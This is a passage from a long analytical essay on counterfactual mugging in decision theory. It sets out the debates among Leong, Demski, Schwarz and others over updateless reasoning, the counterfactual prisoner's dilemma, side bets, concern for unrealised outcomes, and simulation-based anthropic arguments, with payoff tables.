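Leong replies that an agent can learn about a game without having played it, for example by watching other people play or hearing about it from someone who has proved trustworthy. Demski accepts this but asks why such an agent should reason differently from one that learned by playing. Leong thinks theorists who want to understand learning can study repeated games first, without turning this game into a repeated one.

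This is why Demski tolerates finitely many refusals from an agent that is still learning. He compares the agent to someone who keeps seeing the same result and can rationally hedge for a while before trusting the pattern. Leong points out that if an agent faces Omega only once, this sounds very much like permission to refuse.

Demski's standard is loose even for an agent that faces many muggings. Each time the agent plans to refuse a future mugging with a fair coin, it gives up an expected $4,950. It could refuse a thousand of them before changing its policy, giving up almost $5 million in expectation, and still satisfy the standard. Demski says that refusing for a very long time seems bad to him, but he gives no limit.

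The disputed case may be rarer than it seems, though. Leong himself suggests that even if someone set up a mugging before the agent existed, the agent might have time to make a meta-commitment before learning of that mugging. Anyone who has read about counterfactual mugging but has not met Omega has had that opportunity, though a CDT agent gains from committing only if Omega has not yet examined it. Such a person no longer counts as born into the problem, and Demski's advice applies to them directly.

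### Two charges of circularity

Leong and Demski each accuse the other of assuming what they need to prove. Leong objects to using the claim that payers do better on average to show that an agent should care about outcomes it knows did not happen. The average includes those outcomes, so an agent that gives them no weight has no reason to care about the average.

Demski replies that this is not his argument. He starts from himself and Leong, who are discussing the game in general and know that either result is possible, rather than from an agent that has ruled out heads. From their position, paying is the better strategy, and neither of them is missing any information. He adds that the problem needs both outcomes, because without heads it would be a different problem, in which a stranger asks for $100 for no reason.

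His own complaint is that Leong judges the case by whatever reasoning an agent already uses. If everyone did this, an updating agent would conclude that it should update, a CDT agent that it should reason causally, and an EDT agent that it should reason evidentially, so no theory could fail the test.

Leong replies that the problem requires heads to be a counterfactual possibility, and that it is unclear whether a possibility the agent knows to be false has any bearing on its choice. He also thinks Demski settles the question by definition in saying that the role of decision theory is to guide future action. Leong admits that he has no argument from first principles for considering only the actual outcome. He treats it as the default because he thinks an average person would start there. Demski suspects that the average person thinks about duty, honour and consistency, which serve some of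 the same purposes as updatelessness.

Both complaints have some force. An agent that has already seen tails can reject the appeal to averages, as Leong says. But anyone who defends refusing on the grounds that it maximises expected value by updated probabilities likewise assumes that the agent should update. Leong does not need that defence, because he only denies that payers have made their case.

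Demski avoids the first complaint by addressing people who are thinking ahead. He concedes that if the purpose of decision theory were to help an agent with the decision it is currently making, his argument would not make sense and Leong's would. Nesov's agent wants help with such a decision. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who traces much of the wider quarrel between LessWrong and academic decision theorists to a similar difference over what the project of decision theory is.

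The two never fully agree. Leong accepts that agents should commit themselves to updateless reasoning for future muggings, but denies that this settles what to do in a mugging they already face. By then he also thinks that people should reason updatelessly, but because of a new version of the game, which he had published four days after asking his question. Demski still thinks it is right to pay. However, he warns that many parts of his argument fail for agents with limited reasoning ability, and says he has become pessimistic about theories like UDT.

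### A hand instead of $100

Leong suspects that some people accept the argument for paying because $100 is not much to lose. He says the clash between earlier and later preferences might persuade someone to give up $100, but perhaps not to undergo torture. In his variant, Omega asks for the agent's hand on tails, and the prize on heads is that Omega saves the agent's life.

Before the toss, a payer has an even chance of losing a hand, while a refuser has an even chance of dying. Most people would surely prefer the first gamble. After tails, the refuser is alive with both hands, while the payer has lost one and gained nothing. The variant therefore keeps the strong case for the policy but makes the policy much harder to carry out. Anyone who pays $100 on principle should give up the hand too, unless they can explain why the principle stops applying when the loss is greater.

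Demski gives the example of someone who would risk great harm to save your life because they trust you to do the same for them. If you can now save their life by sacrificing your hand, he thinks it is a good deal, since the life at stake could have been yours. Leong objects that this will not persuade an agent that is selfish about counterfactual situations. Demski answers that altruism is not essential, because the agent can reason that it is trading its hand for having its life saved in a situation that could have come about but didn't.

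Much of his example's appeal comes from the sacrifice saving a friend who really is about to die. In Omega's version nobody is in danger, so the agent's only reason to give up its hand is the trade with a situation that never arose. Leong had asked for a reason to accept exactly that trade.

### The sort of person who pays

The blog post *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018) suggests that making this choice is rather like deciding what kind of person you are, or how you are programmed. On this view, you should hand over the money because it is better to be the kind of person Omega would pay.

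The post connects this with the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that people should choose principles of justice as if they did not know what place they would have in society. In the story, a poor man tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before God decided, the poor man had resolved that if he were the rich one, he would give to the other only if he predicted that the other would have given to him. The question is whether the rich man will give now. The story is appealing partly because a rich man's gift helps someone who needs it, whereas Omega's agent helps nobody by paying.

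Leong's contrast is also a problem for the argument. Even if paying settles that the agent has always been a payer, after tails that only puts it in the group that is $100 worse off.

Evaluating an agent's character instead of its acts does not help if the agent still updates, just as choosing a policy did not. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes this point about "global CDT", a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill to apply the causal standard to personalities, dispositions and rules as well as acts.

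In a 2022 blog post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to Arntzenius and colleagues, who welcome the power to bind oneself. He adds that people who had bound themselves to take one box would not decide to take it, because they would be carrying out a plan without deliberating, like automatons. On this view, the advantages of being a payer give someone who is still deliberating after the toss no reason to pay.

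### Good dispositions and bad acts

Schwarz had insisted more strongly on the distinction between dispositions and acts in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), which is based on his referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to UDT. As Schwarz explains it, an FDT agent asks what would happen if FDT recommended each option, including what predictors would then have foreseen.

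In Schwarz's main example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, and no similar situation will arise again. FDT recommends not paying, because people who don't pay are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz finds this advice insane because the victim is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." His complaint also applies to Omega's game, where the agent can no longer be on the heads side.

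A commenter objected in 2022 that FDT would pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand were small enough. If exposure costs $100,000 and the blackmailer misjudges payers and refusers equally often, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only when the error rate is below about one in 100,000. Schwarz replied that such a reliable blackmailer is still possible, and his objection is to what FDT recommends in that case.

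Another commenter defended FDT by arguing that with perfect predictors, nearly all the situations where it does worse are logically impossible. For example, a perfect blackmailer never threatens a refuser, so no refuser is ever ruined. Payers in counterfactual mugging cannot use this defence, because their policy ordinarily produces losses. Even a perfect Omega asks them for money in half of all games, and each time they end up $100 poorer than a refuser would.

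The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a more recent criticism in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). In one of his examples, everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is 99.9 per cent accurate wakes only those he thinks will cut off a leg thirty years later, for no benefit. Being disposed to cut off your leg makes you far more likely to wake, but Bentham's Bulldog argues that once you are awake, you have nothing to gain by doing it. His objection depends on the agent knowing, at the time of the act, how the world is and that the act will bring no benefit.

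Almost everyone who wakes in this story does so because of their disposition, just as Parfit's hitchhiker is rescued because of his. But an agent who sees tails has gained nothing from its disposition. Someone who would keep the leg therefore has even more reason to refuse Omega, and someone who would cut it off to repay the benefit still has no reason to pay Omega.

### What counts as doing better

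Defenders of FDT often reply that their agents get better results. Bentham's Bulldog answers that which agents do better depends on their environment. If a government tortured everyone who believed in FDT, believing in it would leave people worse off. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version called such examples unfair, because for any theory one can imagine an Omega that rewards people for rejecting it. The reader said FDT wins in fair problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker.

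Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if its outcome depends only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Schwarz objects that this phrase is unclear and that FDT does better only if the phrase is read in a way tailored to FDT. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who refuses does better if the dilemma at hand is the request on tails, while an agent who pays does better on average if it is the whole game, starting before the toss. Both versions are fair, so fairness doesn't decide between them.

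Schwarz also questions whether a disposition to take one box is desirable in general. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon predicts what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes there. Everyone can see that they should take both boxes in the demon's game. Agents disposed to take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those disposed to take both leave with $1,001,000. As with Nomega, the value of a disposition depends on which predictors an agent is likely to meet.

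In 2023 a reader replied that demons of this kind are rare, but that real life is full of Newcomb-like problems because people constantly decide whether to trust one another. Schwarz suspected that many of these everyday cases stop being Newcomb-like once we count how much people care about others, integrity and their reputation. Even if the reader is right, such cases are more like Parfit's hitchhiker, where the trustworthy person actually receives the reward, than like Omega's game after a lost toss.

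*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes how Newcomb's problem could plausibly arise in the real world, and it raises a further difficulty for arguments from success. If the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" counts against CDT in that concrete problem, it counts equally against FDT. Schwarz would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that measure. He admits he cannot prove that this is the right measure.

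He does accept that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider which problems its dispositions would lead it to face. LessWrong contributors often say that the real question is which decision procedure one would program into an AI. That changes the question, because a programmer chooses before the toss and for all later tosses at once. Even someone who thinks it rational to refuse on tails could therefore sensibly build an AI that pays.

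Such an engineer could keep CDT and change what the agent wants instead, as Schwarz suggests. A CDT agent with enough pride will defy a blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate with the twin. An engineer could likewise build a CDT agent that would rather pay Omega $100 than feel the shame of refusing. This agent would pay on tails, and an Omega that knew this would reward it on heads.

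## Versions in which the payer comes out ahead however the coin lands

In the standard game, an agent who refuses to pay after seeing tails can argue that paying would have left it $100 poorer. That argument fails in a variant Chris Leong published in December 2019, days after asking why anybody should pay, because the refuser ends up poorer than the payer whether the coin lands heads or tails. LessWrong's entry *Counterfactual Mugging* credits the variant to both Leong and a user called Cousin_it, who came up with it independently.

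### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Omega, here a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and tells the agent how it landed. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Ends with, on heads | Ends with, on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
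| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma between the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails. Each does $100 better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both pay than if both refuse.

Suppose the agent first learns of the game when it is told that the coin landed tails. Omega has already made its prediction. If Omega predicted that the agent would have paid on heads, the agent ends up with $9,900 if it pays now and $10,000 if it refuses. If Omega predicted a refusal, the agent ends up with −$100 if it pays and $0 if it refuses. Refusing is better by $100 in either case, so the agent refuses.

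The same reasoning would also have led the agent to refuse on heads, so Omega predicted a refusal and the agent gets nothing. A payer who sees tails ends up with $9,900 in the situation it knows to be actual. In Nesov's game, refusing forfeits money only if the coin lands heads, whereas here it forfeits money on the side the agent sees, even for an agent born into the problem.

The payer can come out ahead even if the predictor is imperfect. If Omega is right with probability *a*, a payer expects 10,000*a* − 100 dollars however the coin lands and a refuser expects 10,000(1 − *a*), so the payer does better on average whenever *a* is above 0.505. At 90 per cent accuracy, the payer expects $8,900 and the refuser $1,000, though these amounts are no longer guaranteed.

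Leong later published a sharper version in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would choose on the other result and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the game, reports the toss and asks for $1. If it predicted refusal, it does the agent $1 million of damage. Payers therefore lose $1 whichever way the coin lands, while refusers lose $1 million.

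The prediction concerns a hypothetical, but the envelope is real, and if Omega opens it on tails and finds a predicted refusal, it punishes the agent on tails. One reader mistakenly objected that the other result never happened, so the punishment could only affect a self that doesn't exist. Another commenter pointed out that the way the agent decides causes both the prediction and the choice, so an agent that plans to refuse should expect the punishment.

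Replacing the reward with a threat complicates the case. Some people hold that one should give in to bribes but never to extortion, because giving in makes further attempts more likely. Leong answers by stipulating that nobody will ever find out and that Omega will not do this again. The rest of the argument can use the $100 version, which doesn't need this stipulation.

### Two muggings that share a coin

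The dilemma amounts to two counterfactual muggings run on a single toss. In one, Omega asks on tails and rewards on heads, as in Nesov's game. In the other, it asks on heads and rewards on tails. If the coin lands tails, an agent that would pay on either result loses $100 in Nesov's mugging and wins $10,000 in the reversed one. It wins because it would have paid on heads, not because it pays on tails. Without the reversed mugging, an agent that pays on tails loses $100.

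Leong grants that paying in the dilemma does not commit anyone to paying in the mugging. He claims only that the dilemma is a counterexample to the rule behind refusal, which is to compare options using only possibilities consistent with what you already know. He regards this rule as the strongest objection to paying, and an agent that follows it seems to end up with $0 in the dilemma.

But the rule fixes only the coin, not what the agent should suppose about the prediction, which it has not seen. An agent can assume the coin landed tails whether it pays or refuses, and still think that if it pays now, it is very probably the kind of agent that would have paid on heads. Paying then looks worth about $9,900 and refusing about $0. The agent has updated completely on the toss, and it pays for the same reason an EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

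A comment on Leong's follow-up post, *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, evidently by Demski, objects that EDT gets $9,900 on both results if it believes that its responses are sufficiently correlated. Someone who pays in the dilemma but refuses in the mugging can explain, without giving any weight to the other side of the coin, that paying in the dilemma is better even on the side they are on. Leong accepted that his counterexample needs the further assumption that the agent treats its response to heads as independent of its response to tails.

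The table gives the value of paying on tails, compared with refusing, for agents that do and don't make this assumption.

| | Responses fully linked | Responses independent |
|---|---|---|
| **Updated probabilities (heads 0, tails 1)** | +$9,900: pay | −$100: refuse |
| **Original probabilities (heads ½, tails ½)** | +$9,900: pay | +$4,950: pay |

The right-hand column has the same figures as Nesov's game. If the agent's response to heads stays fixed, paying on tails costs $100 on tails and brings $10,000 on heads. An agent that regards its responses as independent has the same reasons to pay or refuse in both games, so it can't pay in the dilemma but refuse in the mugging, as an agent that regards them as linked can. How much we can conclude about the mugging from the dilemma depends on which agent is right.

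### Whether the responses to heads and tails are linked

The case for a link between the choices on heads and tails starts from the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which someone plays against an exact copy of themselves. If one twin sits in a green room and the other in a blue one, the colour gives neither a reason to cooperate or defect, so we should still expect them to choose alike. Heads and tails are like the room colours, because the counterfactual dilemma is symmetrical and the reasons for paying are the same on both sides. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that being updateless never changes an agent's decision in a twin version of an ordinary one-shot game. If the link is complete, the counterfactual dilemma is in effect such a game, and paying in it is no evidence about whether to update.

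Leong objects that the two selves observe different things. A program can pay on the input "tails" and refuse on the input "heads" without contradiction. Sometimes identical programs should behave differently. In a coordination game that Wei Dai devised, two copies of an agent receive different inputs and succeed only if they give different outputs, so copies that assume they must match will fail.

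The original formal definition of UDT also leaves open whether paying on tails makes paying on heads more probable. As McAllister sets it out, the agent relies on a "mathematical intuition", a function that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might run if the agent gave a certain output on a certain input. The question doesn't arise in the revised version, where the function takes a complete mapping from inputs to outputs.

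So the responses need not be linked, but an updating agent doesn't have to be certain that they are. It should pay on tails if paying rather than refusing raises its probability that it would have paid on heads by more than one percentage point, because one per cent of $10,000 is the $100 it gives up. Most agents that decide by weighing reasons will easily meet this condition. An agent that settles each request by a private coin toss will not, nor will one that already knows for certain how it would have answered on heads.

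Leong came to think that an agent might well know it will act the same way on both results without yet knowing whether it will pay, and that paying is then worth $10,000 to it. To break the link between the two choices, he proposed that Omega ask for $200 on one side and $100 on the other. But paying the $200 is still worthwhile if it makes it more than two percentage points likelier that the agent would have paid on the other side. A much bigger gap, say $9,000 on tails and $100 on heads, would make it unreliable to infer one choice from the other, but it would also spoil the comparison that gives the dilemma its force. An agent with good reason to treat the two requests differently might refuse the $9,000 and still have been willing to pay the $100. On tails it would then end up with $10,000, while someone who pays on both sides would end up with $1,000.

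The same difficulty affects the symmetrical game. Refusers end up with nothing only because the same reasoning leads them to refuse on both heads and tails. If the two responses were independent, someone who refuses on tails might have paid on heads. Leong's argument that refusal is a sure loss depends on this link between the responses, so he can hardly ask the agent to disregard it when deciding. A strict CDT agent disregards it anyway, because its choice on tails doesn't cause the prediction, but such an agent already accepts leaving Newcomb's problem with the smaller sum. A commenter on the refined version asked what the new case should add for people who already know that they lose in Omega's games, and it seems to add little for them.

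Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies instead of single acts. In the dilemma, this doesn't help unless the agent also stops updating on the coin's result. An agent that is certain of tails and compares all four policies will pick "pay on heads only", which is worth $10,000 on tails. If the coin had landed heads, it would have picked "pay on tails only" by the same method. It therefore refuses whichever result it sees, Omega predicts this, and it gets $0. One participant in the discussion defended this choice, asking why somebody who knows the result can't refuse in this case and resolve to pay in the other. An agent can have that policy, but it must then follow it whichever way the coin lands, so it is as likely to lose $100 as to win $10,000.

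### From the dilemma back to the mugging

Leong admits that the dilemma doesn't fully commit an agent to averaging over both results, but he sees no obvious stopping point short of that. He thinks an agent that gave weight to unrealised results only in prisoner's dilemmas would be making an unprincipled exception.

An agent that updates and believes in the link doesn't make that exception. It always chooses the act with the best expected result given how the coin landed, so it pays in the dilemma and refuses in the mugging. Demski had already observed in *Two Types of Updatelessness* that a theory can be updateless in all-upside cases, such as this dilemma, but not in mixed-upside ones like Nesov's game. He gave asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal, as an example, and thought it plausible that the two kinds of case call for different mechanisms.

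A reader suggested that an agent could give full weight to the branch it is on and less weight to branches that have closed, with the weight shrinking the further back they closed. At Nesov's stakes, this agent pays if heads keeps more than one hundredth of the weight of tails. The reader offered the scheme as a possibility without arguing for it, but it shows that zero and one half are not the only weights an agent could give heads.

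Cousin_it drew a different conclusion. In the dilemma, an agent that ignores unrealised results is certain to end up poorer than one that takes them into account. He could think of no game in which it is certain to end up richer, and this suggested to him that the agent that takes them into account is more rational. His conjecture holds wherever the payoff depends only on the agent's policy. If some other policy paid more on both heads and tails, it would have a higher average, so an agent that chose by the average would have chosen it. In Nesov's game, however, the payer is $10,000 ahead on heads and the refuser is $100 ahead on tails, so a test for sure losses doesn't count against either agent.

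The follow-up post extends the dilemma to mathematical facts. Omega asks for $100 whether a distant digit of π is odd or even, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other answer. An obvious objection is that the digit could not have been otherwise. Leong replies that in a deterministic universe the coin couldn't have been either, and that we miss the contradiction with the coin because we lack information and with the digit because we lack computing power. Omega only has to predict what the agent would do on receiving a certain message, and an agent can receive the message "the digit is odd" even if the digit is even. Payers again come out $9,900 ahead. Leong infers that one should also pay in the one-sided mugging with a digit of π, but this inference has the same gap as it does with a coin.

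### The side bet

Another argument, from the same discussion, leaves Omega's game unchanged and adds a bookmaker. Before the toss, each agent can bet on the coin at even odds. Suppose an agent that would refuse Omega bets *X* dollars on heads. It ends with *X* on heads and −*X* on tails. An agent that would pay Omega then bets *X* − 5,050 on heads, where a negative stake means a bet on tails. Its results are:

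- Heads: 10,000 + (*X* − 5,050) = 4,950 + *X*
- Tails: −100 − (*X* − 5,050) = 4,950 − *X*

It is $4,950 ahead of the refuser on either result, whatever *X* is.

| Refuser's bet | Payer's bet | Refuser: heads / tails | Payer: heads / tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,050 on tails | $0 / $0 | $4,950 / $4,950 |
| $1,000 on heads | $4,050 on tails | $1,000 / −$1,000 | $5,950 / $3,950 |
| $5,050 on heads | None | $5,050 / −$5,050 | $10,000 / −$100 |

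The $5,050 is half the $10,100 gap between the payer's results on heads and on tails. Betting that much on tails leaves the payer with $4,950 either way, which is the expected value of a policy of paying, calculated before the toss. No choice of bets can put the refuser ahead on both heads and tails. If the refuser stakes *X* on heads and the payer stakes *Y* on heads, the payer's lead is 10,000 + *Y* − *X* on heads and *X* − *Y* − 100 on tails. The two leads always add up to $9,900, so at least one of them is positive.

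A bet on tails can guarantee the payer a profit even if the odds aren't fair. If a winning bet returns a profit of *b* dollars for each dollar staked, a stake of *S* leaves the payer with 10,000 − *S* on heads and *bS* − 100 on tails. Some stake makes both amounts positive if *b* is above 0.01. When *b* is 0.01, the bookmaker's odds imply that tails has a probability of about 0.990, which is also the probability at which a policy of paying stops being worthwhile.

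This is a very good argument for adopting the policy in advance, because someone who dislikes risk can have the gain for certain. But the agent has to place the bet before the result is known, and it has to know Omega's terms to choose the stake. The late-informed agent hears the terms and the result together, and by then nobody will sell it a bet on tails at even odds. This objection was raised as soon as the argument appeared.

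Having placed the bet doesn't give the agent a new reason to pay, either. The payer in the first row hears "tails" and collects $5,050 from the bookmaker, so it ends up with $4,950 if it pays Omega and $5,050 if it refuses. An agent that was going to refuse on tails would have lost its whole stake on heads, since Omega would have foreseen the refusal and withheld the prize, but the coin landed tails. Someone who happened to bet $5,050 on tails without having heard of Omega would face the same choice with the same money.

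## Reasons to pay that survive knowing the result

An agent that learns the rules and the result together has made no earlier plan or bet, but it can still have a reason to pay based on what it believes and wants now. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes two such reasons that can apply even to an agent that came into existence already facing the problem. The agent may care about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads, even though it is sure the coin landed tails. Or it may suspect that it is the simulation Omega uses to predict the real agent.

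### Caring about the heads outcome

Suppose the agent gives each dollar it has a weight of 1, and each dollar it would have received on heads a weight of *w*. This weight is not a probability. The agent is certain that the coin landed tails, and *w* measures only how much it minds what happens on the other side. If Omega is infallible, paying costs $100 on tails and secures $10,000 on heads, so compared with refusing it is worth

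10,000*w* − 100

dollars to the agent, which is positive when *w* is above 0.01. An agent that cares equally about both sides values paying at $9,900, twice the ex ante figure of $4,950, because the ex ante calculation gives each side a weight of one half instead of one. A weight of *w* leads to the same choice as a prior probability of heads of *w*/(1 + *w*), so a weight of 0.01 corresponds to the threshold of 1/101 for a biased coin.

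The threshold is higher if Omega is fallible. If it predicts correctly with probability *a*, paying instead of refusing raises the chance of a reward on heads by 2*a* − 1, so *w* must be above 0.01/(2*a* − 1). This threshold is 0.0125 at 90 per cent accuracy, 0.05 at 60 per cent, and 1 at 50.5 per cent, where the agent must care about heads as much as it cares about tails.

Caring about its counterpart on heads gives an agent a reason to pay only if the agent also thinks that its choice bears on what Omega does on heads. An EDT agent thinks so, since its payment is evidence of what Omega would have predicted. So does an agent that follows timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal that an agent choose as if it determined the output of the computation it is running. But the 2023 post points out that this reason would not lead an orthodox CDT agent to pay. Such an agent could care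 about its counterpart as much as it cares about itself and still refuse, because handing over $100 on tails causes nothing to happen on heads.

At Nesov's stakes, an agent that cares fifty times less about heads than about tails still pays. Lowering the prize to $101 while keeping the price at $100 separates it from a fully updateless agent. The policy of paying is then worth 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100, or 50 cents, so the updateless agent still pays. An agent that gives heads a weight of *w* relative to tails pays only if *w* is above 100/101, or about 0.990. The table shows how much agents with different weights value paying.

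| Weight on heads | Prize of $10,000 | Prize of $150 | Prize of $101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$9,900 | +$50 | +$1 |
| 0.95 | +$9,400 | +$42.50 | −$4.05 |
| 0.5 | +$4,900 | −$25 | −$49.50 |
| 0.02 | +$100 | −$97 | −$97.98 |

An agent with a weight of 0.95 also disagrees with its earlier self. Before the toss, neither result is "the other side", so it weights them equally and would commit to paying for the sake of the $101. After tails, it refuses. Its preference reverses whenever the prize is between *C* and *C*/*w*, where *C* is the price and *w* is the weight. For a price of $100, that range is $100 to about $105 with a weight of 0.95, and $100 to $200 with a weight of 0.5. Partial concern therefore narrows the range of prizes that cause a reversal but doesn't eliminate it. Someone who pays Nesov's Omega to avoid such reversals needs a weight of exactly one.

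### Whether there is anything on heads to care about

Caring about the heads outcome is easiest to defend if that outcome is real. Suppose there is another world where the coin landed heads, and someone there has the agent's memories. Paying $100 then gets that person $10,000, and people give money to strangers on much worse terms.

The agent need not be sure that this world exists. Let *e* be its credence that the world exists, and let *c* be how much it values a dollar there relative to a dollar of its own. Then *w* is *e* × *c*, and the agent should pay if *w* is above 0.01. If it thinks the other world is 10 per cent likely to exist and values a dollar there half as much as its own, *w* is 0.05 and paying is worth a net $400 to it.

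This defence depends on what kind of preferences the agent has. The 2023 post assumes that they are not indexical, meaning that they do not refer to who or where the agent is. Someone who wants there to be less disease has a non-indexical preference, and can want the person in the heads world to have $10,000 to spend on medicine. Someone who wants more money in their own wallet has an indexical preference. For them *c* is zero, even if the other world certainly exists, and nothing in the argument shows that they are making a mistake. A person with both kinds of preference might pay if the heads prize would go to charity and refuse if it would be spent on a holiday.

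Nesov's postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging* rules this defence out by making heads branches rare and stipulating that the agent doesn't care about them. Rarity would be enough even without the stipulation. If there were one heads branch for every thousand tails branches, an agent that cared equally about every branch would give heads a weight of 0.001 relative to tails, and would lose $90 on balance by paying. The stipulation removes even that weight. So a belief in a real heads world can justify paying some predictors, but not the one in Nesov's puzzle. A person who actually met Omega would have no guarantee that heads branches were rare. If they cared fully about their counterpart, a credence slightly above one per cent in a real heads world would be enough to justify paying.

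Caring about an outcome is harder to defend if one believes it does not exist anywhere. After a year without a fire, hardly anyone would pay to have been insured for that year, even though the insurance was worth buying at the start. An agent that pays Omega without believing in a world where the coin landed heads is buying insurance after the fact in the same way.

A payer can reply that people care about some things that never happened. Most of us care whether a friend would have helped if we had been in trouble, even if the trouble never came. But in that case we care largely about what the friend we actually have is like, whereas the $10,000 Omega would have handed over is not a feature of anything the agent has.

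According to the 2023 post, having preferences about counterfactual worlds is one way to describe being updateless. This makes the reason easy to state but limits its force, because anyone who pays an infallible Omega can be described as having a weight above 0.01. The description alone therefore can't persuade someone who is undecided. It gives a reason to pay only to agents that find, on reflection, that they care what would have happened, and it isn't inconsistent not to care.

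### The agent as Omega's simulation

The agent may suspect it is a simulation because of how Omega might predict its choice. Suppose Omega predicts by running a simulation so detailed that the simulated agent has the same experiences as the real one. If the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent hearing "tails" and being asked for $100, and gives the real agent $10,000 if the simulated one pays. If the coin lands tails, Omega needs no prediction, so it runs no simulation and asks the real agent for the $100. Either way, exactly one agent hears "tails", and it cannot tell whether it is real.

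Let *s* be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. If it is, paying causes Omega to hand over $10,000 in the real world and costs only simulated money. If it is real, paying costs $100. Compared with refusing, paying is therefore worth

10,000*s* − 100(1 − *s*) = 10,100*s* − 100

dollars, which is positive when *s* is above 1/101. At *s* = ½ it is worth $4,950.

The expected value of paying again equals its ex ante value, because heads is still as likely as tails after the agent updates on everything it heard, including "tails". This reason to pay also holds under CDT, since a simulated agent's payment causes the reward.

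*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) credits the idea to several people, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2005 and the statistician Radford Neal in 2006. It is usually applied to Newcomb's problem. If a CDT agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, it values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both, because taking one box has a 50% chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

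An agent that reasons this way no longer takes Omega at its word, because if it is the simulation, the coin landed heads and what it heard was false. Nesov described Omega as "absolutely honest and trustworthy, no word-twisting", so an agent that is certain of this, and believes it applies to what simulated people hear, has an *s* of zero and refuses to pay. A defender of paying might say that Omega is honest with everyone it meets, and that running a simulation isn't telling anybody anything. But the argument for paying requires that the agent could be the simulated person, so it is awkward to leave that person out when asking whether Omega has lied.

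An agent that isn't certain needs very little doubt. Let *q* be its credence, before it hears the result, that Omega predicts by simulations of this kind. It could then come to hear "tails" in three ways:

- Omega simulates and the coin landed heads, with probability *q*/2.
- Omega simulates and the coin landed tails, with probability *q*/2.
- Omega uses another method and the coin landed tails, with probability (1 − *q*)/2.

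The agent is a simulation only in the first case, so *s* is *q*/(1 + *q*), which is above 1/101 when *q* is above 0.01. If *q* is 0.05, paying has an expected value of about $381. Unlike mere doubt that the coin landed tails, the simulation hypothesis gives the agent a reason to think the prize is still on offer, because it explains why someone would hear "tails" when the coin landed heads while the reward still depends on their answer.

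### One half or one third

To set *s*, the agent needs a rule for dividing its belief among the people it might be. Philosophers call this self-locating belief, and their standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters toss a coin, wake a sleeper once on heads and twice on tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of one half, and "thirders" think one third.

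*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 LessWrong post, lists three main rules. The self-indication assumption (SIA) generalises thirding, and makes the agent's credence in each possibility proportional to the expected number of people in it who have the agent's evidence. The other two rules are versions of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which keeps the original probability of each world and has the agent reason as if it were a random member of some reference class within that world. One version uses a narrow class, containing only people with the same evidence, and the other uses a wider class.

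If Omega simulates the agent only on heads, exactly one person hears "tails" whichever way the coin lands, so SIA and narrow SSA both set *s* at one half. Wide SSA gives a different answer if its reference class consists of the agent and its copies, whatever they hear. On heads, the class has two members, the simulation that hears "tails" and the real agent that hears "heads", so a random member has an even chance of hearing "tails". On tails, the only member is certain to hear it. Given "tails", the odds of heads against tails are therefore 1 to 2, so *s* is one third and paying is worth about $3,267.

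The figure of one third depends on the class being very small. If the class has *N* members on tails and *N* + 1 on heads, *s* is *N*/(2*N* + 1), which is about 0.476 when *N* is 10 and approaches one half as the class grows. All these values are far above 1/101, so the choice of rule makes no difference at Nesov's stakes.

It does make a difference when the prize is small and Omega simulates more often. Suppose Omega runs its simulation whichever way the coin lands. On heads, only the simulated person hears "tails", and their answer determines the reward. On tails, both the real and the simulated person hear it, and the simulated person's answer affects nothing. The table gives the prize above which each kind of agent will pay $100. Judged before the toss, the policy of paying breaks even at a prize of $100.

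| | SIA (thirding) | Narrow SSA (halfing) |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | $100 | $50 |
| **EDT** | $200 | $100 |

With SIA, the agent is equally likely to be each of the three people who hear "tails". A CDT agent weighs a one-third chance of causing the reward against a one-third chance of losing $100, so it pays exactly when a policy of paying is profitable on average. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence of what its copy does, so it counts the loss as certain on tails, which SIA makes twice as likely as heads. It pays only if the prize is more than $200, so it turns down a prize of $150 even though paying would gain $25 a game on average. With narrow SSA, the CDT agent assigns a probability of one half to heads and only one quarter to being the real agent on tails. It would pay for a prize of $60 and lose $20 a game on average.

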